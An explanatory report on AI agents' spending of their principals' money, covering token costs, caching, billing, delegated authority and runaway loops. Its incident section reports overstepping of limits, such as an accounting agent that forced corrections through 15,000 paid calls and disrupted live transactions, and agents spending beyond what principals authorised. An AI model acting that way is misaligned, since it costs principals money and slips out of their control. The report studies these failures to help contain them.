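# AI Agents Spending Their Principal's Money on Compute, API Calls and Subscriptions

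## How an agent comes to spend someone else's money

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. People use agents to write and test programs, search the web, manage cloud computers and buy things. Almost all of this costs money, and the agent has none of its own, so the bill goes to its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The principal may learn the amount only afterwards. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account so that it could scan DN42, a hobbyist network, and noticed the cost a day later, when the card was charged $6,531.30.

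### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a command or rent a server. A program called the *harness* does those things for it. The harness sends the model the principal's request and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run, such as reading a file or querying a paid database. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and inputs. The harness finds the tool call in the model's reply, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* condenses this process into six lines of code.

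In a worked example in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's model, Claude, fixes a bug in a program's login code. In the third turn, Claude calls one tool to edit the faulty file and another to rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. In the fourth turn, it reports the fix in a sentence without calling a tool, so the loop ends.

Companies count turns differently, which affects what a limit on turns means. Anthropic counts each pass round the loop as a turn, so the login repair took four. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness of the company's own coding agent, uses the word for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which can include many rounds of model use and tool calls. Anthropic's definition is more useful for tracking spending, because each pass costs money.

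A tool call costs money because model providers charge for text, measured in *tokens*, the units into which a model's software cuts text before processing it. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives an example in which the words "the cat sat on the" and the space after them make six tokens. Providers charge for both the tokens that go into the model and those that come out. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness has to send the whole conversation again each time, and the principal pays for that too. If the tool has its own price, the principal pays that as well.

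An agent can also start another agent, called a *sub-agent*, to do part of its task. The sub-agent runs its own loop and uses its own tokens, and the same principal pays for both agents.

In the bare loop the only way out is a reply without a tool call, and nothing guarantees that one will ever come. Harness builders therefore add other exits: a maximum number of turns, a budget in tokens or dollars, a time limit. Anthropic's toolkit for developers has settings for a turn cap and a dollar cap. If the developer sets neither, the loop runs until the model finishes. Florida Atlantic University's advice is to decide on the stop condition before writing anything else, since the alternative is a task that "quietly burns your API credit overnight". (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another company's service. Agents reach most models this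 way.)

### Internal and external spending

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own budgets, divides what an agent consumes into two parts. *Internal* spending is the model's own computation, measured in fresh tokens. If c₁ is the number of fresh tokens in turn 1, c₂ the number in turn 2, and so on, then internal spending up to turn k is c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, and the spending still to come is the total for the finished run minus that sum. This measure is lower than the number of tokens on the invoice, which also includes the conversation that the harness resends every turn.

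*External* spending is what the agent's actions commit in the outside world, such as a fee per search, a purchase order or a rented machine. It can involve several resources at once. In a warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from real enterprise data, the agent has to track dollars, weeks and storage space together. More stock can bring in more revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later.

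Internal and external spending are recorded in different places. All internal spending passes through the harness, which can count every token, and Anthropic's toolkit ends each run with a message that gives cost and usage. Other vendors set the prices for external spending and usually bill for it themselves. External spending also isn't proportional to internal spending. A reply of a few dozen tokens, costing a fraction of a cent, can launch a machine that costs more in an hour than the whole conversation did, and a token limit doesn't cap the machine's cost.

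### Ways of paying, and what ends the spending

How much an agent can spend by mistake depends a good deal on how the principal pays. *Metered billing* charges by the amount used, with no fixed total. Anthropic's usage-based plans for large companies, for example, include no allowance, and Anthropic charges its API rates from the first token. Some API customers also pay in arrears, through a single invoice at the end of the month. Under such an arrangement no balance runs out, so the spending continues until the calls stop or reach a limit that somebody has set separately.

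Prepaid credit, which the customer buys in advance and draws down, does not always cap spending. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes the simple version, in which calls stop when the credit is gone. It also notes that a request costs money even if the customer's software stops waiting for it, provided it was on track to succeed. But prepaid accounts usually offer automatic recharge, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a threshold, and with recharge on, the balance no longer limits spending. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, automatic recharge is on by default when a customer sets up an account, while a monthly ceiling on recharges is optional. Even with recharge off, access may continue for a while after the credit is gone, and OpenAI deducts the resulting negative balance from the next purchase. The company warns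 customers not to treat the prepaid balance as an instant cutoff.

A *subscription quota* is the amount of use that a fixed recurring fee covers. Most of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. A subscriber who has not enabled usage credits cannot spend more than the fee, because the service blocks further requests until the reset. With usage credits enabled, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, requests beyond the quota continue at standard API rates until the subscriber reaches a monthly spend limit (which may be "unlimited") or the balance runs out with automatic recharge off. The app displays a notice when it switches to usage credits, but there may be nobody to read it if the agent is working at night.

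*Amazon EC2*, the price page for Amazon Web Services (AWS) virtual machines, sets an hourly charge that runs from launch until somebody stops or terminates the machine. The charges continue even if the agent that launched the machine is no longer running. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that a stopped machine can still incur storage charges, and that some AWS services bring machines back. Elastic Beanstalk relaunches machines that a customer stops, and OpsWorks treats a machine terminated from outside the service as a failure and restarts it. A customer who disables a geographical region while machines are still running there keeps paying for them but can no longer reach them. An agent that has set up a system of this kind therefore has to shut it down in the right order, through the services that started each part.

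Recurring services are the least likely to stop on their own, because they keep charging without further action from anyone. Software subscriptions from Amazon's marketplace continue after a customer closes their account unless the customer cancels them, and customers who reserve machines for a fixed term are charged until the term ends. A single tool call can therefore lead to monthly payments for years after the agent's run has ended and its harness has stopped tracking its spending.

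Of these arrangements, only a quota with paid overflow switched off limits the principal's spending to a sum known in advance, though prepaid credit that does not recharge comes close. With the rest, something besides the form of payment has to stop the spending.

### Access to a credential and authority to spend

An agent can spend someone else's money if it holds, or can use, a credential. An *API key* is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and the provider charges the account behind the key. A *cloud role* is a set of permissions that an account holder gives to a program, usually through short-lived credentials. A *stored card* is a payment card whose details are saved in a browser or a merchant's account, where an agent that operates the browser can use it. When an agent pays with a stored card, the seller may not know that an agent is involved. *Identity Management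 for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users in this way, and recommends access tokens (digital passes, unrelated to tokens of text) that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent acting on it.

Credentials tend to grant more access than the task needs. InfoQ describes a small agency whose chatbot was designed to use one inexpensive model. Its access keys worked for every model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, because the keys carried full access and Amazon enables all models by default. Attackers who stole the keys gained the same access.

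An agent's credentials are therefore a poor guide to what its principal has agreed to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. It uses "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates for a task, under stated conditions, and "approval" for an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. But a principal normally states a goal and leaves the agent to choose how to reach it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from a set of records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, and permission for one need not cover the other. The same problem arises with money. An agent with the key to a paid search service can run ten thousand searches, but the person who handed over the key may have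 had twenty in mind, and the key does not record that limit.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that authorisation should be explicit, specific to one task and revocable, so that permission for one job does not cover everything in the account. On this view, revocation has to stop pending automated work as well as cancel the credential. This matters in the cloud, where a machine keeps running after the key that launched it stops working. For purchases from merchants, *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several new protocols. Google's expresses the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, while Visa's lets a merchant verify the agent. An ordinary API key includes no such mandate or verification.

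Until such records are common, the loss falls mostly on the principal when an agent spends money it can access but has no authority to spend. The AWS customer agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, unless Amazon's own breach caused it. If the customer's usual card fails, Amazon may charge any other valid payment method on the account, so a card with a low limit does not cap the debt. OpenAI considers refunds for used credit only for confirmed unauthorised use or a billing correction, and a run that the principal started with its own key is hard to present as either.

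Consumers in the United States have statutory protection against unauthorised payments, but it may not cover payments made by their AI agents. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that it has ended. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples, and whether software counts as a "person" is open to argument. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes under this rule. The association has an interest in that reading, because its member banks would otherwise bear some of the loss, but the legal analysis in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reaches the same conclusion.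 Credit cards offer slightly more protection. A payment still counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that strayed from its instructions, but the cardholder can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

### How an agent differs from an employee with a company card

Organisations have long let people spend money that is not theirs. Like an agent, an employee with a company card can do more than the employer intends. The usual checks are a card limit, a monthly statement and a manager who reads it. These work fairly well because a person makes purchases one at a time, during working hours, and knows that someone will ask about them.

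An agent can make hundreds of purchases before the first one appears in the cost data. InfoQ reports that Amazon's cost data can run up to 24 hours behind, a delay that is tolerable for human mistakes but too long for a program that creates servers in a loop. Agents also work in parallel. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, which for an order may mean paying twice. Agents also work at night and over weekends, when someone who would notice an odd bill may not be watching.

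The employee who overspends can also face an awkward conversation, a repayment or a dismissal, and most people would hesitate before renting five large servers for a small job even if no rule forbade it. An agent pays no bill and draws no salary. Unless the harness includes prices in the conversation, the model may have no price information, and whether it would act sensibly on that information has to be tested.

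Can developers make an agent careful with its principal's money through instruction, planning or training? And what has to limit the spending when the agent is not careful?

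## What a run costs and how much of it is wasted

Even a successful run can cost far more than its length suggests, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. On the fiftieth turn, the principal pays again for the opening instructions and everything the agent has read and written since.

### The price of a long conversation

Suppose a run starts with s tokens of context (instructions, tool descriptions, the principal's request) and each turn adds d tokens, which include the model's reply and the tool's result. The model reads s tokens on turn 1, s + d on turn 2, and s + (k − 1)d on turn k. Over n turns, the input adds up to

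n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. With s = 10,000 and d = 2,000, a run of 50 turns uses 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens. A run of 200 turns uses 2,000,000 + 39,800,000 = 41.8 million, which is about fourteen times as many tokens for four times as many turns.

The starting context can be larger than a developer expects, because tool descriptions count towards it. Anthropic's browser toolset adds about 6,600 tokens to every request, according to the company's *Pricing*, even if the agent never opens a web page. Over 200 turns, that adds up to about 1.3 million tokens.

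### What caching changes

Providers reduce the cost of resending with *prompt caching*. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and charges less to reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. Anthropic's most capable general model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20, a fortieth of the input price. On most of Anthropic's other models, a cache read costs a tenth of the input price. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from October 2026, shows the same one-tenth ratio for GPT-6 Astra, with input at $10, cache writes at $12.50 and cached input at $1. Google also charges a tenth of the input price on one of its Gemini models, plus an hourly storage fee.

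If caching works perfectly, the harness writes each token to the cache once and reads it back on every later turn. The writes come to s + (n − 1)d tokens, and all the remaining input is cache reads. For the two runs above, the input costs:

| | 50 turns | 200 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2.95 million | 41.8 million | 14.2 |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $23.60 | $334.40 | 14.2 |
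| Fable 5.2, perfect caching | $1.65 | $12.36 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, perfect caching | $4.19 | $46.49 | 11.1 |

Caching cuts the Fable 5.2 bill by more than 90%, but the longer run still costs 7.5 times as much as the shorter one. The Astra figures use OpenAI's short-context prices, but OpenAI doubles its input prices for long prompts. The 200-turn conversation ends at 408,000 tokens, so the real Astra bill could be higher.

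Caching also makes the model's output a larger share of the bill. If the model writes 500 tokens a turn, the output of the 200-turn run costs $4 on Fable 5.2, which is about 1% of the bill without caching and about a quarter with it.

Savings in practice are smaller than in this example. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents that integrate caching wrongly, explains that a new prompt has to begin with exactly the cached text to get the discount. A harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions would lose the discount on everything below it. If a slow set of tests takes longer than the cache lasts, the next call has to write the whole conversation to the cache again. Near the end of the 200-turn run, that call would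 cost about $4 instead of 10 cents.

### What agents spend on programming tasks

The formula assumes that every turn adds the same amount. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens in real runs. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2, tried each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times in the same harness, for a total of 16,000 runs. The benchmark consists of real software issues from GitHub, with tests that check each repair. The models are no longer the newest, so the patterns matter more than the totals.

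On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Most of the difference was in input tokens. The paper calls the growth in input exponential, but resending a steadily growing conversation produces the slower, quadratic growth described above.

The researchers also broke down the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in dollars as well as tokens, even though an output token on that model costs fifty times as much as a token read from the cache. In one run they traced turn by turn, the cost of rereading the conversation rose smoothly. Total costs spiked when something new entered the conversation, such as a file, a test result or a long passage the agent wrote.

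The paper gives two figures for how much runs on the same task vary. The abstract reports that total tokens can differ by up to 30 times, while the body reports that the most expensive run costs about twice as much as the cheapest. The figures differ so much because the first is an extreme and the second is an average. For each model and problem, the researchers divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by that of the cheapest, then averaged the ratios over the 500 problems. A principal who repeats a task can expect the bill to double now and then, but a spending limit also has to account for the rare thirtyfold case.

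When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Because they compared runs on the same problem, the pattern can't be explained by expensive problems being harder. It doesn't show that the extra spending was useless, because an agent that takes a wrong turn early will both spend more and fail more often. Stopping that agent sooner would save money but wouldn't necessarily produce a better answer.

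The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Around half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 repeated an earlier action on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repeated themselves less and used fewer tokens. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking of models by token use held even on the 230 problems that all eight models solved.

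Every model failed on 100 of the problems. On these, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million tokens more than on the problems that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The researchers suggest that models keep exploring and rereading because they can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them, but the study did not test this explanation directly. Models differ a good deal in how long they persist with tasks they can't solve, so the choice of model partly determines how much a failed run costs.

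Nor can a principal easily tell in advance which tasks will be expensive. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person, and the correlation between their ranking and the ranking by tokens was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. (The models' forecasts of their own costs were also poor.)

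### How the wording of a task changes the bill

The principal can influence the cost somewhat by how they describe the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested this on five problems from SWE-bench Verified, with twelve descriptions of each. These ranged from a full specification with eight sections to a bare "user story", a short account of what the user wants and why. One description was the raw output of the failing tests, and another gave away the solution as a check on the method. Kimi K3 attempted every version fifteen times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 2,700 runs in all.

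Cutting the full specification down to the user story raised the average cost by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. Cost rose on all five problems, by between 13% and 115%, but with so few problems the average is uncertain (the 90% interval is 5% to 59%). The share of problems solved did not measurably change.

Longer descriptions were not always better. Removing the assumptions, edge cases or success criteria made no clear difference, but removing the acceptance scenarios (concrete examples of what should happen in a given situation) added 7% to the number of turns. At low reasoning effort, the raw test output was the cheapest description on four of the five problems, though it had none of the structure of a specification. An engineer may therefore save the principal money by pasting in the error message. Smékal concludes that descriptions help when they are concrete about which cases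 must pass.

The reasoning setting affected cost more than the wording of the description did. Average cost rose from about 12 cents a run at low effort to 56 cents at maximum effort, where the choice of description changed the cost by a smaller percentage.

No description made the cost more predictable. Repeated runs of the same description typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either side of their average. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four runs will cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold average in Bai and colleagues' data. Variation of that size would almost never produce a thirtyfold gap, which suggests that in the extreme pairs one run went badly wrong or stopped very early.

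Smékal's breakdown of the bill differs from the one for Sonnet 4.5. Output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and 96.3% of the input came from the cache. The split depends on prices and how well caching works. An output token on Fable 5.2 costs 200 times as much as a cache read, compared with 50 times on Sonnet 4.5, so output matters more to the bill at current prices than it did in the earlier study. Using fewer turns saves money in either case, because each turn adds another reading of the conversation and another reply.

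### Needless tool calls

Some turns happen only because the agent made an unnecessary tool call. The tool's fee may be the smallest part of the call's cost. Anthropic charges nothing extra when Claude fetches a document from the web, but it estimates that a typical research paper is 125,000 tokens long. On Fable 5.2, writing those tokens to the cache costs $1.25, and rereading them over another 40 turns costs $1 more.

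*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for needless tool calls. The researchers have the model answer each question with and without the tool, and score both answers from 0 to 1. The model *needs* the tool if its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard. The *utility* of the call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. A call is needless in the strict sense if the unaided answer was already good enough, and wasteful in a broader sense if its utility was zero or negative. The researchers then let the model decide whether to call the tool and compared its choices with the best possible ones.

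In one study, seven models did six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. One task was to describe 500 people, products and other things mentioned in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when forced to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85, so searching didn't raise its average score. With the best choices, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94, so it searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions. Other models made cruder mistakes. Llama 3.2 searched every time, while Mistral 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70. It would have scored 0.83 if it had searched every time.

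A needless search can also make a good answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 150 of the 500 questions well without help, and search worsened 32% of those answers. When asked about "Sky Blue", it correctly described the colour. After a search, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and the answer's accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58.

The calculator results are harder to excuse because a calculator doesn't return misleading web pages. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of multiplication problems without the calculator, but used it on 66% of them when it was available. The calculator was free, but each call added a step for the model to process.

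The gap between a model's choices and the best policy overstates how much a better decision-maker could save. The best policy in the study picks the better of two answers after seeing both. Some of the difference between the answers is chance, so always picking the higher score makes the possible gain look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues call this policy an upper bound that no agent could follow in practice. They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these classifiers predicted need fairly well but utility much less reliably. That makes sense, because need depends on what the model already knows, while utility also depends on what the tool will return.

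### Context copied to sub-agents

Sub-agents can make a job cheaper or much more expensive, depending on the context they start with. In the example above, one agent running for 200 turns reads 41.8 million tokens. Four sub-agents running for 50 turns each, each starting with the original 10,000 tokens, read 11.8 million in total. The saving is smaller if they have to find information again that the first agent already had.

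If each sub-agent instead inherits the parent's conversation, the principal pays for that conversation as input on every turn of every sub-agent. With m sub-agents, n turns each and h inherited tokens, the extra input is m·n·h tokens. A hundred sub-agents that each inherit 200,000 tokens and run for 20 turns add 400 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, that is $80 if every token comes from the cache and $3,200 if none does. Runs with this many sub-agents are plausible, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises that the model can coordinate hundreds, or even more than a thousand.

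A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, describes this happening in Codex. A user left a job running overnight in an old session with a long history and woke to find 4% of the usage allowance left. The user's wife had run the same set-up in a new session. The two sessions started similar numbers of sub-agents, 360 in the old one and 352 in the new, but the old one used 2.6 times as much. Another user, with Codex's help, traced the difference to a default setting that passes the parent's retained conversation to each sub-agent, except for items such as the parent's reasoning. The comparison involves only two machines and OpenAI did not confirm the explanation, but it fits the figures.

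According to the thread, the main agent could request a narrower copy or none each time it started a sub-agent, but Codex had no setting to change the default. The suggested remedy was to give the agent a written instruction, which it might not follow, and to set a firm limit on the number of sub-agents open at once.

### What counts as waste

Some of this spending is waste by any definition, because the principal could have had the same result for less. Examples include missing a cache discount, sending sub-agents a history that none of them uses, and repeating an identical call when nothing has changed, which can go on for hours in a runaway loop.

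Exploration is harder to judge. If an agent spends 20 cents following up a hunch that has a one in five chance of saving $3 of further work, it saves 60 cents on average, so the hunch is worth trying. Yet four times out of five, the 20 cents will look wasted. Judging the spending fairly requires knowing whether the expected benefit justified the cost given what the agent knew at the time, and logs of tokens and tool calls don't record that. Bai and colleagues' count of repeated file views has the same limitation, since opening a file again after editing it may be careful work. They also acknowledge that redundancy does not account for every expensive run.

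A run's length is also a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Smékal's first experiment had a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 runs, most often those with sparse descriptions. Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 finished successfully. The lower limit would have wasted the money spent on those runs by stopping them before they produced anything.

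## Runaway loops and retry storms

A run in a *runaway loop* keeps acting and spending without getting closer to its goal. Unlike the runs that Smékal cut off too early, it would not finish however many turns it had. How a loop starts largely determines which safeguard can stop it.

### A tool that keeps failing

The simplest loop begins with a tool that can't do what the agent needs. The agent calls the tool, reads an error message, changes something small (a date format, a file path) and calls it again. Each attempt looks reasonable given the last error, and a person might well do the same two or three times. But no variation will work if the cause is something the agent can't change, such as a damaged record or a missing permission.

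An accounting agent reportedly spent about $50,000 in under an hour in a retry loop. Pogorelec (2026) covered the case for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail and attributes it to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. By Churchill's account, a global financial-services provider had an agent reconciling anomalies in its ledger, with direct read and write access to its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, which marks missing data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid API calls and disrupting live transactions. Churchill does not name the company, date the incident or explain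 how anyone noticed.

The figures work out to about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. At Fable 5.2's input price, $3.30 pays for over 400,000 uncached tokens, and a model needs far longer than a quarter of a second to process that many. If the figures are right, the agent was probably making many calls at once, or paying for something other than a language model.

### Agents that answer each other

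Two agents can loop without any error. The first sends the second a draft to check, the second replies with a question, the first expands the draft and asks for confirmation, and the second asks for more changes. Each agent's run ends normally, with a reply that contains no tool call, but the harness passes that reply to the other agent as a new request. A turn limit on each run may therefore never take effect.

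The best-known case is a $47,000 bill from 2025. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a company called GetOnStack had four agents researching market data, and two of them exchanged requests for help and clarification for 11 days. rapidflowautomation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes the original account to an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, and identifies the two as the analysis and verification agents. The team reportedly assumed that the rising bill came from user growth.

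The $47,000 total is doubtful because the reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to only $25,658. An 11-day loop that ended in the fourth week could account for at most $24,640 of that, even if it caused all the spending in the last two weeks. The mismatch was probably in the original post, because *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed first-person republication by Data Party THU, gives the same total and the same costs for the first and last weeks.

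Accounts of how the team noticed also conflict. In rapidflowautomation's version, somebody finally checked a dashboard. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the team found out from the monthly invoice. TinyFish, a vendor newsletter, reports that the team could watch the loop but could not stop it from software. ZenML points out that GetOnStack was also promoting a product to prevent such failures.

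The mechanism is easier to believe because researchers have observed it. Galileo Research's *The Agent Security Gap* (2026) summarises *Agents of Chaos*, a study that ran six agents with email accounts and a shared chat server for two weeks. Two of the agents kept a conversation going for about an hour.

### Clients that restart or compress their context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. TinyFish observes that runaway runs used to end by accident when the window filled and the API returned an error. Larger windows have removed that stop, and so has *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and the harness continues from the summary.

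Compaction can cause a loop. If the summary, the standing instructions and the files the agent immediately reopens nearly fill the context window, the harness has to compact again, and each compaction is another model call over a long text. Restarts can also cause a loop, because a client that crashes may reload the session, resend the conversation and resume the work that made it crash.

A Codex user found signs of both runaway loops and retry storms, and posted an analysis of the logs in *GPT-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user's allowance reset at about 12:15 p.m. on 29 July 2026 and was gone by about 4 a.m. the next day. In that time Codex made about 25,660 calls and completed none of the images it was supposed to generate. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, or once every 23 minutes on average (the user's figure of 5.5 minutes doesn't fit those totals). Several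 sessions compacted their context 13 or 14 times within a single minute. The user noticed because the app slowed down and went blank and the allowance ran out. The user suspects a fault in the client, but the cause is unconfirmed.

The allowance limited the loss. Over a somewhat longer period, the logs showed 9.31 billion tokens of context, 97.9% of it from the cache. On a metered account, those cached tokens alone would have cost about $9,100 at GPT-6 Astra's price for cached input.

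### Faulty loops in code the agent wrote

An agent can also write a program that runs up charges after the agent itself has finished. *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes such a case from around 9 June 2026. The user had asked Build, Google AI Studio's app-building agent, for a web application. The code it produced called Google's Gemini model in a loop whose exit condition was never met, so the program made paid calls until the user stopped it. The user calls the charge very high but doesn't give the amount or say how they noticed it. Google Cloud's billing support declined to handle the dispute and sent the user to the forum.

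A maximum number of attempts in the finished program, or a limit on the API key it used, would have helped here. A turn limit on the agent would not have, because the calls came from the program. Before giving generated code a real key, developers can also run it against a stand-in for the paid service that counts the calls and charges nothing.

### How retries multiply

Ordinary software retries failed calls too, usually without telling the agent. A tool call may pass through a software library, then a gateway that manages the company's API traffic, then an intermediate service, before it reaches the system that fails. If each of these three layers makes up to three attempts, one tool call becomes

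3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls

If the agent then reads the error and tries the tool five times, the total is 135. With four attempts per layer instead of three, the 27 becomes 64, an example that the study site awesome-everything takes from Google's reliability handbook. An engineer writing on the programming site DZone describes a platform where every team had chosen a sensible number of retries for its own layer, but nobody was responsible for the total.

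It matters whether a setting counts attempts or retries. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a five-layer system in which "three retries" at each layer increase the load on a database 243 times. That figure is 3⁵, so it counts three attempts per layer. Three retries after an initial attempt would make four attempts per layer, and the load would increase 4⁵, or 1,024, times. In AWS's software libraries, a maximum of three attempts means one initial request and two retries.

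A *retry storm* can also sustain itself when an overloaded service fails some requests, the retries add to the load, and more requests fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls a failure that grows through this kind of feedback a "cascading failure". An agent can create this feedback by itself, with no other customers involved. In an example from tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, an agent hits its rate limit, its retries hit the limit too, and the failed attempts to recover use up the user's whole token allowance.

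Not all of these calls cost money, since a provider may charge nothing for a request it rejects at once. Timeouts are riskier, because a provider such as Anthropic may still charge for the abandoned request. Suppose the timeout is too short for a prompt of 200,000 uncached tokens, which costs $1.60 on Fable 5.2. If the provider charges for all 135 attempts, the principal pays $216 and gets no answer.

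AWS generally advises retrying low-cost operations at only one layer. tianpan.co suggests at most two or three retries for the whole stack, so that if the library retries, the gateway and the agent loop don't. For an agent, the library is usually the best place to retry, because a retry there doesn't use a model turn. When the library's retries run out, the error message should say so, or the model may start its own.

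### Temporary and permanent errors

A retry makes sense only if the same request might succeed later. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents a 2026 retry algorithm that customers currently have to switch on, describes two kinds of error that are retried. *Transient* errors include dropped connections and internal server faults. *Throttling* errors mean the service is refusing requests because they are arriving too fast. All other errors, such as a denied permission, an invalid input or a missing resource, go back to the program without a retry.

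The software has to check the specific error code, because the broader status number doesn't always show whether a retry could work. Status 400 normally means a faulty request, and retrying is pointless if the code is ValidationException, but a 400 with the code RequestTimeout is worth retrying. An error that usually isn't worth retrying can also be temporary. For example, a request for a newly created machine can fail as "not found" and succeed a few seconds later, because the machine may not be visible yet to every part of the cloud service.

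Agents complicate the rule because they can change the request. An ordinary program gains nothing by resending an invalid date, but a model can read the error, correct the date and succeed. The harness should therefore allow a corrected attempt or two after an invalid input. It should not allow retries after a denied permission or an empty account, since rewording the request won't fix either, and should report the problem to the principal. If a tool returns every failure as "something went wrong", neither the harness nor the model can tell these cases apart.

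### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

*Exponential backoff* lengthens the wait after each failure. *Jitter* adds randomness, so that clients that failed together don't all come back together. AWS combines them as

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2ʳ)

where r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the next and so on. The base is 0.05 seconds for transient errors and 1 second for throttling. After a throttling error, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 20 seconds for every later retry. Jitter is especially useful when hundreds of sub-agents share one rate limit and hit it at the same moment.

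Backoff slows spending but does not stop it. At the 20-second ceiling, the average wait is 10 seconds, so a client with no retry limit could still send more than 8,000 requests a day.

A *retry budget* limits retries across many requests. In AWS's version, each client starts with 500 points (AWS calls them tokens, but they aren't text tokens). A retry uses 14 points after a transient error and 5 after throttling. A successful retry restores the points it used, and a request that succeeds on the first try restores 1 point. When too few points remain, the client returns errors without retrying. AWS estimates that the budget starts to drain once more than about 22% of requests fail with transient errors. In a complete outage, the budget allows 35 retries.

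Each client normally has its own retry budget, so a hundred sub-agents in separate processes have a hundred budgets. The budget also never blocks an initial request. If the model reads an error and writes a new tool call, the library treats that call as an initial request, so the agent can keep making calls after the budget is empty.

A *circuit breaker* counts recent failures and, once they pass a threshold, refuses all calls to the service, including new requests. After a pause, it usually lets a test call through to see if the service has recovered. AWS prefers retry budgets because a breaker switches a system abruptly between two modes, which is hard to test and can delay recovery. This objection is weaker for an unattended agent that spends money, because a breaker that trips by mistake delays the job, but without one the agent can spend the principal's money all night.

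All of these methods respond to errors, and many runaway loops produce none. The two agents in the $47,000 case received a normal answer every time. The Codex user found no login, quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors in the logs. In the ledger case, a breaker could have cut off the formatting tool, but the agent might have kept looking for other ways to correct the record.

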